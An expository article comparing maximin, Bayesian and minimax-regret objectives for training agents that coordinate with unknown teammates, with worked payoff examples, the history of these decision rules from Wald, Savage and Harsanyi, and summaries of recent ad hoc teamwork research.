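# Worst-case, Bayesian and regret objectives for coordinating with unknown teammates

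## The problem and three definitions of success

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of cooperating on a shared task with unfamiliar partners, without prior agreement. A designer controls one player, the agent (called the "ego agent" or "focal player" in some papers). The other players, its partners, are either people or systems that other people built or trained. The designer can't change the partners or find out in advance which ones the agent will meet.

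Training or judging such an agent requires a definition of success, and three are in use. The agent can aim to do as well as possible with the worst partner it might meet, to do well on average under an assumed distribution of partners, or never to fall far short of what was achievable with the partner it actually got. These aims can call for quite different behaviour, and researchers disagree about which to use.

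*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) put the problem to AI researchers as a challenge and illustrated it with an accident. Somebody falls off a bicycle in a foreign park, and several strangers run to help. Someone should call an ambulance, someone should check the victim's breathing, and someone should look for a doctor. The strangers all want the same thing, but they have no plan and don't all speak the same language, and nobody knows who has a phone, who has had first-aid training or who can run fast. Software faces the same problem when different developers send rescue robots to the same earthquake, or when a trading program has to work with old programs that nobody can alter any more. The paper contrasts ad hoc teamwork, which is closer to a pick-up game, with RoboCup, the annual robot soccer competition, where one group usually designs a whole team and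 can build in "locker room agreements" before the match.

In one of their cases, the partner is less capable than the agent and knows less. The designer cannot improve the partner, so the task is to find the agent's best behaviour given the partner as it is. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) lists the standard assumptions as no prior coordination, no control over teammates, and an objective that the players share at least in part. This last assumption is looser than in the bicycle accident, where the objective is fully shared, and it lets partners differ in how much they care about the others' rewards or how strongly they avoid risk. One of the paper's examples is a surgical robot that has to work with surgeons of very different habits and expertise.

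The setting has also become more practical since 2010. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) expect that language-model agents from separate developers will have to work together, and doubt that anyone can write a communication protocol for every situation or make all parties follow it. They tested 32 models on small mazes. Two agents each saw a 6 × 6 maze with about half the cells hidden, and their combined views showed the whole maze. They had to find a route by talking and agree on every move. Almost every model did worse when paired with a copy of itself than when it worked alone. In one run with two copies of xAI's grok-3, one agent gave coordinates as (row, column) and the other as (column, row). The mix-up didn't show at once because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in both systems.

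These models date from 2025, and the size of the drop may well have changed since. But the order of the coordinates is a clear example of a convention, which is one of several equally good ways to coordinate and works only if both sides follow it. Neither order is better, so an agent can't work out which one its partner will use just by being good at mazes.

### Why "cooperate well with anyone" is not yet an objective

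Stone and colleagues asked for an agent able "to efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which every team member can contribute. This is clear enough as a research challenge, but it doesn't give a designer a way to choose between an agent that does very well with fast partners and badly with slow ones and an agent that does passably with both.

If one agent does at least as well as another with every partner, and strictly better with some partner, the designer should prefer it. Wald (1950) called such a decision rule "uniformly better" than the other in *Statistical Decision Functions*, a founding text of statistical decision theory. In most pairs of agents worth comparing, neither is uniformly better.

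No single agent is guaranteed to do as well as possible with every partner. An agent can come close if the task is long and early mistakes do little harm, because it has time to observe its partner and adapt. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which no agent can do this. Two players each take one of two objects, once and simultaneously, and they succeed only if they take different ones. One possible partner always takes object 1 and another always takes object 2. If the agent takes object 1 with probability $p$, it succeeds with probability $p$ alongside the partner who takes object 2, and with probability $1-p$ alongside the partner who takes object 1. These probabilities add up to 1 for every $p$, so any gain with one partner is an equal loss with the other. An objective is a rule for deciding how to trade off success with one partner against success with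 another.

### Definitions and formulas

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every history the player may have seen. A policy chosen before play can still respond to the partner, because an agent that remembers what its partner has done can tell one kind of partner from another and adjust. For example, "wait two rounds, then go wherever the partner went" is a single policy. Here $\pi$ denotes the agent's policy and $\sigma$ denotes the partner's. If there are several teammates, $\sigma$ covers the whole group.

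The partner set $\Sigma$ is the collection of partner policies over which the designer defines the objective. The return $U(\pi,\sigma)$ is the total reward that $\pi$ earns with $\sigma$, on average over whatever chance there is in the task and in the two policies. The best response to $\sigma$ is the policy that earns the most with it, and what it earns is that partner's best-response value:

$$U^*(\sigma) = \max_{\pi} U(\pi,\sigma)$$

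Finding a best response can take some thought even when the partner is completely predictable, because the agent's actions can affect what the partner does later. Stone and colleagues summarise an example that Stone and Kraus worked on the same year. Two players take turns pulling levers that pay out at random. The agent knows the average payouts and can pull any of three levers. The partner can pull only the two worse ones and starts out knowing nothing about them. It tries any lever it hasn't yet seen pulled, and otherwise picks the one with the best record so far. Playing alone, the agent would pull the best lever every time. With this partner, it may be better to sometimes pull a worse one, so that the partner sees the result and chooses better afterwards.

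Regret is the distance between what was possible with a partner and what the agent got:

$$R(\pi,\sigma) = U^*(\sigma) - U(\pi,\sigma)$$

Regret with a given partner is never negative, and zero means that no policy could have done better with that partner. It is measured against the return of an agent that knew from the first move who the partner was, so even an excellent agent will have some regret if it needs a few rounds of lower return to find out.

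Last, a prior $\beta$ is a probability distribution over the partner set, which the designer chooses before play; $\beta(\sigma)$ is the weight on partner $\sigma$. With that the three objectives are short. Maximin is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\sigma \in \Sigma}\ U(\pi,\sigma)$$

For each policy, find the partner with whom it earns least, then take the policy for which that lowest return is highest. The Bayesian objective is

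$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{\sigma \in \Sigma} \beta(\sigma)\, U(\pi,\sigma)$$

Here the designer weights the return with each partner by the probability of meeting that partner, adds up, and takes the policy with the largest total. Minimax regret is

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\sigma \in \Sigma}\ \bigl[\,U^*(\sigma) - U(\pi,\sigma)\,\bigr]$$

The regret objective measures how far a policy falls short of the best result possible with each partner. It selects the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

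Villin and colleagues use the same quantities to grade a finished agent, reporting its average return, lowest return and largest regret with partners it did not train with. They think the lowest return matters most when the result must never fall below some level, and give casualties in surgery as an example. Keeping the largest regret small guards against choices that earn the agent far less return than it could have had.

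Two bits of algebra help to locate the disagreement. The first is a point Wang and colleagues make: once the prior is given, it makes no difference whether one averages returns or regrets. The average regret of a policy is

$$\sum_{\sigma} \beta(\sigma)\,R(\pi,\sigma) = \sum_{\sigma} \beta(\sigma)\,U^*(\sigma) - \sum_{\sigma} \beta(\sigma)\,U(\pi,\sigma)$$

and the agent's policy doesn't appear in the first sum on the right. Whatever maximises average return therefore also minimises average regret. There is no separate "Bayesian regret objective" to argue about, and the choice between return and regret matters only to someone who looks at the worst case.

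If every partner has the same best-response value $c$, maximin and minimax regret pick the same policies. The regret of policy $\pi$ with partner $\sigma$ is then $c - U(\pi,\sigma)$, so regret is largest with the partner that gives the lowest return. The two objectives can pick different policies only when some partners allow a higher best return than others.

### A small example

Suppose the agent has three choices. It can go Left, where there is a job worth 10 that takes two. It can go Right, where there is a job worth 6 that also takes two. Or it can work Alone on something small, worth 3. It chooses once, before it has seen the partner do anything. There are four possible partners: L always goes left, R always goes right, N never turns up, and S undoes everything, including whatever the agent does by itself. The returns are:

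| Agent's choice | with L | with R | with N | with S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Alone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The best-response values come from reading down the columns. With L the most the agent can earn is 10, by going Left. With R it is 6, by going Right. With N, who is never there to help, it is 3, by working Alone. With S it is 0, and every choice is a best response. So the values are 10, 6, 3 and 0, and subtracting each entry from the top value in its column gives the regrets:

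| Agent's choice | with L | with R | with N | with S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Right | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Alone | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Working Alone beside L, for instance, earns 3 where 10 was possible, a regret of 7. The S column is all zeros in both tables because no action can earn anything with S, so no action falls short of the best possible result. With N, a less extreme partner, going Left or Right also earns nothing, but 3 was possible, so the regret is 3.

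The agent can also randomise, and then its row in either table is the weighted average of the rows it mixes. An agent that chooses between Left and Right by tossing a fair coin earns 5, 3, 0 and 0 on average with the four partners, and its regrets are 5, 3, 3 and 0.

The three objectives favour different behaviour. Under maximin, all policies tie if the set of partners includes S, because every policy scores zero with S. Without S, maximin selects Alone. A Bayesian designer who thinks the four partners are equally likely will choose Left, but one with other beliefs may not. Minimax regret selects a random mix of Left and Right, and never Alone, whether or not the set includes S.

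### Where the objectives come from

All three definitions come from statistics and are older than ad hoc teamwork. Wald studied an experimenter who has to act, for example by accepting or rejecting a batch of manufactured goods, without knowing which probability distribution the observations come from. A decision function tells the experimenter what to do after any given observations, including whether to pay for more. The problem above is very nearly the same, with the unknown partner in place of the unknown distribution, the policy in place of the decision function, and the rounds an agent spends learning about its partner as the cost of observation. Wald used losses rather than the returns used above, so his rule minimises the largest expected loss and is called "minimax". Reversing the sign gives maximin.

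Wald also described the Bayesian solution, which he accepted as optimal for an experimenter who knows the prior. But he held that in many problems one cannot assume that a prior exists, and that where it does exist, the experimenter usually doesn't know it. For those situations he thought minimax "a reasonable solution". He also framed the problem as a game between the experimenter and Nature. He conceded that Nature can hardly want to harm the experimenter, but wrote that acting as if it did was "perhaps not unreasonable".

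Regret came from the statistician Leonard J. Savage, who had worked in the same wartime research group at Columbia University as Wald. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011), a history of the period, describes Savage's 1951 review of Wald's book. In it, Savage measured loss as the most one could have earned in the actual state of the world minus what one did earn, which is regret as defined above. He complained that Wald had not distinguished this from negative income, so the usual shorthand, Wald for maximin and Savage for regret, is a little too simple. He called minimax with negative income ultra-pessimistic and pointed out that in some cases no amount of observation would change what a person following it does. He also noted that the two measures coincide when the best obtainable income is zero in every state, which is a special case of the equal best-response values above.

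The name "regret" appears in Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), though according to Giocoli he adopted the word only half-heartedly. The same book contains the classic argument for the Bayesian objective. Savage proved that a person whose preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility under a personal probability distribution, which need not be based on long-run frequencies. He therefore stands at the start of both the regret and Bayesian traditions, but by 1961 he had left the former and was calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure".

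Stone and colleagues did not argue for any of the three definitions by name, but their method for comparing two agents in effect uses the Bayesian one, because it totals scores over random draws. Given a pool of potential teammates, the evaluator picks a task at random, then draws at random a team of at least two that can reach a minimum expected score on it. The evaluator removes one member at random and records the team's score with the first agent in the empty place, then with the second. After repeating this, the evaluator adds up each agent's scores. The agent with the larger total is considered the better ad hoc team player for that pool and that range of tasks.

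This is the Bayesian objective in the form of a test, with the random draws as the prior. Stone and colleagues also write that a successful agent "must perform well with any set of teammates with which it is presented", and a sum of scores can't establish that. If L, R and N are drawn equally often, an agent that always goes Left beats one that always works Alone by 10 points to 9 for every three draws, although it earns nothing with two of the three partners. Whether this ranking is wrong depends on how far one trusts the draws to resemble the partners the agent will meet. Fifteen years later, Wang and colleagues still define the goal of ad hoc teamwork as maximizing expected return over a distribution of partners at evaluation time. They add that the designer doesn't know this distribution, and that existing methods commonly train on partners drawn uniformly from whatever set their designers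 could write or generate.

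## The case for the worst case, and where it breaks down

Maximin requires only the partner set and the returns. The Bayesian objective also requires a prior, and minimax regret also requires the best-response value for every partner. Villin and colleagues point out that computing these values takes a lot of computation as the task gets harder or the partner set gets larger.

It also comes with a guarantee. Let $v$ be the return that a maximin policy $\pi^*$ earns with its worst partner. Then

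$$U(\pi^*,\sigma) \ge v \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in \Sigma$$

and no policy can promise more. The promise holds under every prior too, because an average of numbers that are all at least $v$ is itself at least $v$. A policy tuned to one prior gives no such protection if the prior is wrong. In the example from the previous section, with S left out, working Alone secures 3, while going Left may earn nothing.

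Villin and colleagues extend the guarantee to partners outside the set who each behave much like some partner inside it. If each new partner's action probabilities differ from those of a partner in the set by less than $\varepsilon$ in total, the lowest return falls by less than $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon T^2 r$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $r$ is the largest reward in a single step. This bound is loose. In one of their experiments, with three rounds, a top reward of 5 and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it allows a drop of 11.25 from a guaranteed return of 3. They can't prove a similar bound for the average return, because all the new partners might resemble the worst of the old ones.

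The guarantee matters most when a result below some level is intolerable, as in the surgical example. If any policy can keep the return above that level with every partner, the maximin policy does. But $U$ is an average over chance, so a policy with a high guaranteed return can still occasionally lead to disaster, unless the designer penalizes disasters heavily in the reward.

### Opponents and teammates

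Maximin has a further justification in zero-sum games, where whatever one player wins the other loses. Savage sets out the argument in the 1972 edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* and credits it to the mathematician John von Neumann. In stone, paper, scissors, a player who picks each with probability one third cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, and the opponent can do the same. Von Neumann proved that if each player has finitely many strategies and may randomise, the most that one player can secure equals the least that the other can hold that player to. Wald drew the consequence that neither player gains by finding out the other's strategy. A player therefore gives up nothing by playing safe against a good opponent, because the opponent could have enforced that result anyway.

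The argument for planning against the worst case assumes an opponent who wants to bring it about. In a shared task, a partner who lowers the agent's return also lowers its own. A teammate is even less like an enemy than Wald's Nature is, since a teammate wants the agent to succeed. The remaining argument is that the designer doesn't know which partner will come. Partners may be incompetent or have somewhat different preferences, and a guarantee holds whatever their motives. But not knowing which partner will come is no reason to expect the worst one in particular.

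*Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) makes this distinction in a game that does have an enemy. A Blue team plays a Red team, and their payoffs also depend on a hidden "type". Blue can get a guarantee that holds for every type by treating Nature as a third, hostile player who picks the type. The paper warns that the resulting strategy can be far too pessimistic, because it ignores what Blue knows about how often each type occurs and may be tailored mostly to the hardest type, even if that type is rare. Red's hostility gives Blue a reason to prepare for Red's best move, but not for the least favourable type.

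The same difference shows up in training. In zero-sum games, an agent that trains against copies of itself keeps meeting opponents that look for its weaknesses, and it learns to fix them. In cooperative games, the copies avoid each other's weaknesses because exploiting them would lower the shared reward. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) aims to bring the search for weaknesses into cooperative games. The obvious method is to train an adversary, in the partner's seat, to minimise the return that the other player, the victim, tries to maximise. The paper uses a small matrix game to show why this fails. One of the adversary's actions, E, gives both players −1 whatever the victim does, so the adversary always plays E and the victim learns nothing about how to play with anybody else. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage,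 because the adversary acts against its own interest in the original game.

### When every policy ties

Partner S in the example has the same effect as action E, so all policies tie under maximin when the set includes S. They tie even though the policies differ a great deal with the other three partners.

A tie can also include only some of the policies. If we replace S with a partner who fixes the return at 2 whatever the agent does, no policy can guarantee more than 2, and every policy that works Alone at least two thirds of the time guarantees exactly 2.

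Villin and colleagues describe how a complete tie can stop an agent from learning. Suppose a second learner adjusts the weights on the training partners to lower the agent's return. It can put all the weight on partners with whom the agent gets the worst possible score whatever it does. The agent then stops improving, because nothing it tries changes its score.

Their remedy is to require a "non-degenerative" partner set, meaning that for every partner in the set, at least two policies earn different returns with that partner. They think this is realistic for most cooperative tasks, where teammates behave reasonably or at least can't cancel everything the agent does. Of the four partners, only S fails this condition.

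If the agent can randomise, the condition prevents all policies from having the same lowest return. Suppose they did, and call that return $c$. Then no action could earn less than $c$ with any partner. A policy that gives every action some probability could earn exactly $c$ with a partner only if every action earned exactly $c$ with that partner. The condition excludes such partners, so this policy would always earn more than $c$, which contradicts the assumption. Without randomising, a tie is possible. In the game with two objects from the previous section, "always take 1" and "always take 2" both have a lowest return of 0, and only a random choice does better.

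But the condition is easy to meet. If S is changed slightly so that working Alone beside it earns 0.01 instead of 0, the set of four partners becomes non-degenerative, and maximin's only answer is to work Alone.

### When the least useful partner decides

Removing S leads to the same answer because N, the partner who never turns up, remains. N easily meets Villin and colleagues' condition, since going Left with N earns 0 and working Alone earns 3. An agent that works Alone with probability $q$ earns $3q$ with N and at least that much with L and R. Its lowest return is therefore $3q$, which is highest when $q = 1$. The unique maximin policy is always to work Alone, which gives up 7 with L and 3 with R.

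Maximin still selects Alone if the job on the left is worth 10,000 instead of 10, or if working Alone is worth 0.03 instead of 3. The answer changes only when working Alone is worth exactly 0, in which case every policy ties.

No policy's lowest return can exceed the smallest best-response value in the set of partners. The partner with the smallest value therefore limits what any policy can guarantee. If only one policy reaches that limit, maximin must select it, however poorly it does with the other partners. The same problem can arise in statistics. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Minimax statistical procedure* warns that the minimax principle sometimes gives an unreasonable answer, and that one should then use a procedure with a larger maximum risk.

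Excluding saboteurs from training doesn't solve this problem. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) used an adversary to train an agent for a cooperative cooking game. To prevent sabotage, they first trained a generative model to imitate cooperative partners and then froze it, so the adversary could only choose which of these imitations the agent would play with. They still decided against having the adversary minimise the agent's return, reasoning that it would just look for the worst partners the model could produce. They wanted it to find partners with whom a better agent would have done well. N is not such a partner, because even a better agent would have no joint job to do with it.

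The example also shows how little a maximin designer values information. Suppose the agent could give up 0.1 of its return to learn exactly which partner it has before it chooses. It would then earn 9.9 with L, 5.9 with R and 2.9 with N. The lowest of these is below the 3 that it gets by working Alone without knowing its partner, so a maximin designer would reject the offer, and would do so for any amount above zero. A Bayesian designer who thinks L, R and N equally likely would give up as much as 3, because knowing the partner raises the average return from 3.33 to 6.33.

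According to Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, this was the crux of Savage's objection to maximin. Sadler agrees that in some cases no experiment has any value to a person who follows maximin. He adds that a Bayesian will also refuse to pay for some relevant experiments, so a refusal does not by itself show that the rule is bad. Here, though, the agent gives up 6.9 with L to save 0.1 with N.

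### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known attack on maximin as a rule of choice in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He was responding to the philosopher John Rawls, who had argued that people would use maximin to choose their society's institutions if they didn't know their own place in it. Harsanyi's first example is a person in New York with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job starts the next day, so taking it requires a flight, which might crash. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job and the worst outcome of going is death, so maximin requires staying, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. Harsanyi says that by the same reasoning nobody could ever cross a street.

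He thinks the underlying mistake is a failure of continuity. As the probability of a bad event shrinks towards zero, so should its influence on the decision. Under maximin, the event has full influence however small its probability. In the agent's example, Alone corresponds to the New York job and N to the crash. If L turns up every time except once in a million, going Left averages almost 10 and working Alone earns 3, but maximin still selects Alone.

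Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, but argues that it does so only when the policy it recommends has an expected utility close to the highest available. In the surgical case, a Bayesian designer can be cautious too. Suppose that failing at a joint job injures the patient, and the designer scores it as −1,000 instead of 0. If L and N are the only possible partners, working Alone then has the higher expected return whenever the chance of meeting N is above about 0.7%. At a 5% chance, the Bayesian and worst-case designers both choose Alone, but at one in a million only the worst-case designer does.

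His examples have a weakness as an argument against Wald, because people know a good deal about the risks of flights and streets, whereas Wald recommended minimax for problems without a known prior. A designer with no idea how common N is can't say it is too rare to matter. But few designers know that little. A designer who can't estimate how common N is may still be confident that most partners turn up, and maximin makes no use of that knowledge.

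Rawls answered Harsanyi that "maximin is a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic institutions of a society and not for small decisions. Harsanyi replied that his counterexamples had nothing to do with scale, and asked at what number of people the right principle was supposed to change. His reply seems right for teamwork too. A large deployment isn't a reason to use maximin unless there is also some other reason, such as a minimum return that must be guaranteed. Harsanyi did accept maximin as an approximation where it lets the analyst do without information that is hard to get, for example in the theory of optimal taxation.

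### What a defender can reply

One reply is to keep maximin and break its ties by a second criterion. Rawls had a rule of this kind, mentioned in a footnote by Harsanyi, that compares two societies by their worst-off member, then, if they tie, by the second worst-off, and so on. Applied to partners, with S back in the set, the rule compares returns from lowest to highest. Left gives 0, 0, 0, 10; Right gives 0, 0, 0, 6; and Alone gives 0, 3, 3, 3. Alone wins on the second-lowest return. This breaks the tie, but the choice then depends on N. A designer could instead break the tie by average return. That requires a prior, and since every policy ties when S is in the set, the choice would then depend entirely on the prior.

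Tie-breaking helps more in longer tasks. Suppose the agent plays the example without S for five rounds with the same partner and sees where the partner went after each round. An agent that always works Alone earns 15 with everyone. An agent that works Alone in the first round and then best-responds to what it has seen earns 43 with L, 27 with R and 15 with N. Both guarantee 15, so they tie under maximin, but any sensible second criterion favors the agent that adapts. This result depends on the agent being able to see its partner's choice while working Alone. If it had to go Left or Right to see its partner, trying this would reduce its total with N by 3, and always working Alone would again be the only maximin policy.

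Villin and colleagues found such a tie in their three-round repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. The maximin agent's worst partner defected every time. The agent saw little else in training and never learned what to do when a partner cooperates. The paper suggests that another policy with the same worst-case return could do better with other partners.

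The payoffs support this. One of the training partners played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. An agent that always defects earns 5, 1 and 1 with this partner. An agent that defects, cooperates after seeing its partner cooperate, and then defects again earns 5, 0 and 5. This second agent can still defect throughout with a partner that always defects, so it keeps the guaranteed 3. Villin and colleagues also hoped for a lower largest regret, but that seems impossible here because their partner set includes a copy of the agent itself. To secure 3, a policy has to keep defecting for as long as its partner does, so two copies of it defect throughout and earn 3 each when they could have earned 12 each. The resulting regret of 9 is the largest they report for the maximin agent.

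A designer who cares about a minimum return can also require only that minimum. Wald's theory allows for this. He noted that some errors cause deaths and others only lose money, and that a designer may want to cap the probability of the serious ones and choose among the decision rules that meet that limit. If an average return of 1 is enough in the example without S, the agent can secure it by working Alone one time in three and going Left the rest of the time. With L, it then averages 7.67, instead of the 3 it would get by always working Alone. With N, however, it gets nothing two times out of three. If the minimum has to hold on every occasion, the only option is to always work Alone, which is the maximin choice.

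The other main reply is to restrict the partner set. With only L and R, the maximin policy goes Left with probability 3/8 and Right with probability 5/8. This earns 3.75 with either partner, more than working Alone, so the agent cooperates. Likewise, Lauffer and colleagues drop action E by admitting only partners whose policy is a best response to somebody, which raises the payoff the victim can guarantee from −1 to 0.5. The result then depends on which partners the designer admits. Leaving N out amounts to giving it probability zero, but including it lets it determine what the agent does, however unlikely it is.

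## The case for assuming a distribution of partners

Maximin gives N the same influence whether it appears every day or once in a million days. With a prior, the designer can give N any weight from zero to one, and N's influence on the agent grows with that weight. Theoretical arguments also support the Bayesian objective, even for a designer who would rather not specify a prior.

### Consistency and dominated policies

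The best known of these arguments rests on Savage's axioms. One of them, the sure-thing principle, requires a choice between two policies to depend only on the partners with whom their returns differ. Maximin violates this principle. Suppose the possible partners are L, R and a third with whom Left and Alone earn the same amount. If that amount is 0, maximin ranks Left and Alone equally. If it is 3, maximin prefers Alone, although the third partner gives no reason to prefer either. A Bayesian ranking is the same in both cases, because the third partner adds the same amount to both averages.

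The axioms also require the designer to rank any two policies. A designer who has no idea how common N is might reasonably decline to rank Left against Alone, and then Savage's theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also doesn't determine what the prior should be, so two designers can satisfy every axiom while one chooses Left and the other Alone.

A second argument needs only the weaker demand that a designer not use a policy if another is uniformly better in Wald's sense. A maximin designer should accept this too. A policy is undominated if no other policy is uniformly better. If there are finitely many partners, actions and rounds, and the agent may randomise, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected return under some prior that gives every partner a positive weight. Wald proved theorems of this kind for statistical decisions.

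A policy that dominates another has a higher average return under every prior with positive weights, so a policy that is best under such a prior must be undominated. The other half of the proof uses a fact that Villin and colleagues rely on in one of their proofs, that any randomised policy is equivalent to a lottery, held before play, over finitely many policies that don't randomise. If each policy is plotted as a point whose coordinates are its returns with the various partners, the lotteries make the points fill a solid with flat faces. An undominated policy lies on the surface, and a plane can touch the solid there with all the other points on it or below it. The slope of the plane gives a positive weight for each partner, and scaling these weights to add up to 1 gives the prior. With infinitely many partners or rounds, the result needs further conditions.

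We can see what the theorem excludes by leaving S out and giving the agent a fourth action, Hover, which earns 4 with L, 1 with R and 0 with N. No other single action does at least as well with all three partners, but tossing a coin between Left and Alone does better with each of them, earning 6.5, 1.5 and 1.5 on average. Hover therefore can't be the best choice under any prior.

However, the theorem excludes much less than a Bayesian might hope. With weights of 0.3 on L, 0.5 on R and 0.2 on N, the original three actions each average 3, so every mix of them is Bayes-optimal, including maximin's choice of Alone and the mix that minimax regret selects. The theorem therefore doesn't refute either rival objective. But it does let us test a policy by finding the priors under which it makes sense and asking whether anyone could believe them. For example, if L occurs in all but one of a million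 cases, no prior close to that frequency supports working Alone.

Partners who don't help are rarely hostile and are usually busy with something else. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, built test tasks around such partners. In one of them, two players move on a grid with a reward tile in each corner and another in the centre. A corner tile gives a reward only if both players reach it, and that reward is worth 1 to some players and nothing to others. The centre tile gives 0.2 to a player who gets there alone. Players can't leave a reward tile once they reach it. An agent that has to commit early should head for a corner it values whenever the chance that its partner will join it there is above 20%. Under maximin, the agent always goes to the centre if the set of possible partners includes anyone who would go elsewhere. The agent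 also sees a noisy signal of its partner's goals, and with a prior it can use that signal to better estimate the chance that its partner will join it.

### Learning which partner has come

When play lasts more than one round, the agent can learn from its partner's actions. Type-based methods learn using an explicit list of hypotheses about the partner. The main example is Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) present in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*. It is named after Harsanyi's theory of games in which players lack information about each other and Richard Bellman's equation for planning ahead.

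The designer first lists some types. A type is a complete partner policy, which may adapt to the agent by learning. The designer then gives each type $\sigma$ a prior weight $\beta(\sigma)$.

During play, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability that the type gave to the action the partner actually took, and rescales so that the weights add up to 1. If $b_\tau$ is the partner's action in round $\tau$ and $h_\tau$ is the history before it, the weights after $t$ rounds are

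$$\beta(\sigma \mid h_t) = \frac{\beta(\sigma)\prod_{\tau<t}\sigma(b_\tau \mid h_\tau)}{\sum_{\sigma'}\beta(\sigma')\prod_{\tau<t}\sigma'(b_\tau \mid h_\tau)}$$

This is the posterior. The agent then plays a best response to it, by choosing the action with the highest expected total reward. In a repeated game where actions $a$ and $b$ give the agent reward $r(a,b)$, the value of action $a$ after history $h$ is

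$$Q(h,a) = \sum_{\sigma}\beta(\sigma\mid h)\sum_{b}\sigma(b\mid h)\,\Bigl[r(a,b) + \max_{a'} Q(hab,a')\Bigr]$$

where $hab$ is the history with the new pair of actions added, and $Q$ is zero after the last round.

Suppose L, R and N go left, go right and stay away, respectively, on only 80% of days, and do each of the other two things on 10%. The agent sees what its partner did each day, starts with equal weights on L, R and N, and for simplicity looks only one day ahead. On the first day Left is worth 3.33, Right 2 and Alone 3, so the agent goes Left, but the partner stays away. The weight on N rises to 0.8 and the chance of finding the partner on the left falls to 17%, so the agent works Alone on the second day. That day the partner goes left. L and N now have weights of 0.47 each and Left is worth 4.3, so the agent goes Left again on the third day.

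An agent that looks further ahead can also consider what an action would reveal about its partner. The original HBA kept the posterior fixed while it planned. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) analyses a version that updates its weights along every future it considers, as in the formula above. This version will try an action just to find out who its partner is, if it expects the information to gain more reward later than the action gives up now. The number of futures grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so in practice the agent has to look only a few rounds ahead or examine a sample of futures.

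Albrecht and colleagues extend a theorem by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer to show when this updating works. If the partner keeps to one type, and that type is on the list with a positive prior weight, the agent's predictions eventually become as accurate as one likes, though the agent may never learn which type the partner is. In one of their examples, two types both cooperate if the agent cooperated in the previous round. If it didn't, one type starts defecting permanently with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. An agent that always cooperates predicts both types perfectly but can't tell them apart.

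A partner who switches types is harder to handle. If one type always plays A and the other always plays B, both types have probability zero once the partner has played both actions, and the formula divides zero by zero. Adding the probabilities over the rounds instead of multiplying them avoids this, but it can go wrong in other cases. If the partner always plays A and the alternative hypothesis is a type that plays A half the time, the weight on the correct type settles at 2/3 and the weight on the other at 1/3, however long the agent watches.

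Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested HBA in a foraging game, where players on a grid must combine their strengths to pick up heavy items. In the largest test, with three players and eight items, the list of types contained neither partner's true policy. HBA still finished 83% of games, compared with 73 to 75% for three learning algorithms that didn't use types. With a posterior that favoured recent actions, it earned over three times as much per step as any of those algorithms. The six people who played the same games finished all of them. In a small game, a list of types can evidently be good enough even if it omits the partners' true policies.

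### Where the weights come from

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy gave every type on the list the same prior weight. Most training does so without mentioning a prior at all. Suppose a designer collects partners $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$ and trains the agent with one of them drawn at random in each episode. The agent then learns to maximise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}U(\pi,\sigma_i)$$

which is the Bayesian objective with a weight of $1/n$ on each partner in the collection and zero on everyone else. Other training schemes have their own implicit priors. Self-play puts all the weight on a copy of the agent, and fictitious play, which pairs the agent with its own earlier versions, spreads the weight equally over those. Villin and colleagues note that designers often neglect this part of the problem and concentrate on making the partners diverse.

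Equal weights depend on how the designer counts partners, so they aren't neutral. With L, R and N drawn equally often, Left averages 3.33 and Alone 3, so the agent learns to go Left. Suppose the designer then splits N into two types, one who stays at home and one who goes to the next town. Neither ever turns up, so the task is unchanged. But with four partners drawn equally often, Left averages 2.5 and Alone still averages 3, so the agent learns to work Alone. Adding partners to make a population more diverse changes the weights in the same way, even if the designer doesn't intend it.

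Another approach is to estimate the weights from records of play. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) described each human partner by a vector $z$, representing traits such as style, skill and reaction speed. The agent maximises its expected return over a distribution of $z$. To get the distribution, they trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The first network compresses a player's behaviour in a recorded game into a vector. The second predicts the player's next action from that vector and the player's history so far. Training also pushes the vectors towards a standard normal distribution, so the designers can draw a new vector and use the second network to simulate a new, plausible partner. The agent practises with a new partner in every episode.

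The records can come from people or from simulated partners. If human records are scarce, the designers can train the model mostly on simulated play, run the few human games through the first network, and draw new vectors from the region where those games fall. In a cooperative cooking game with real players, the method outperformed earlier ones with either source of data. Liang and colleagues also found that training on human data worked much better than earlier publications had suggested, especially in a new, more complicated kitchen.

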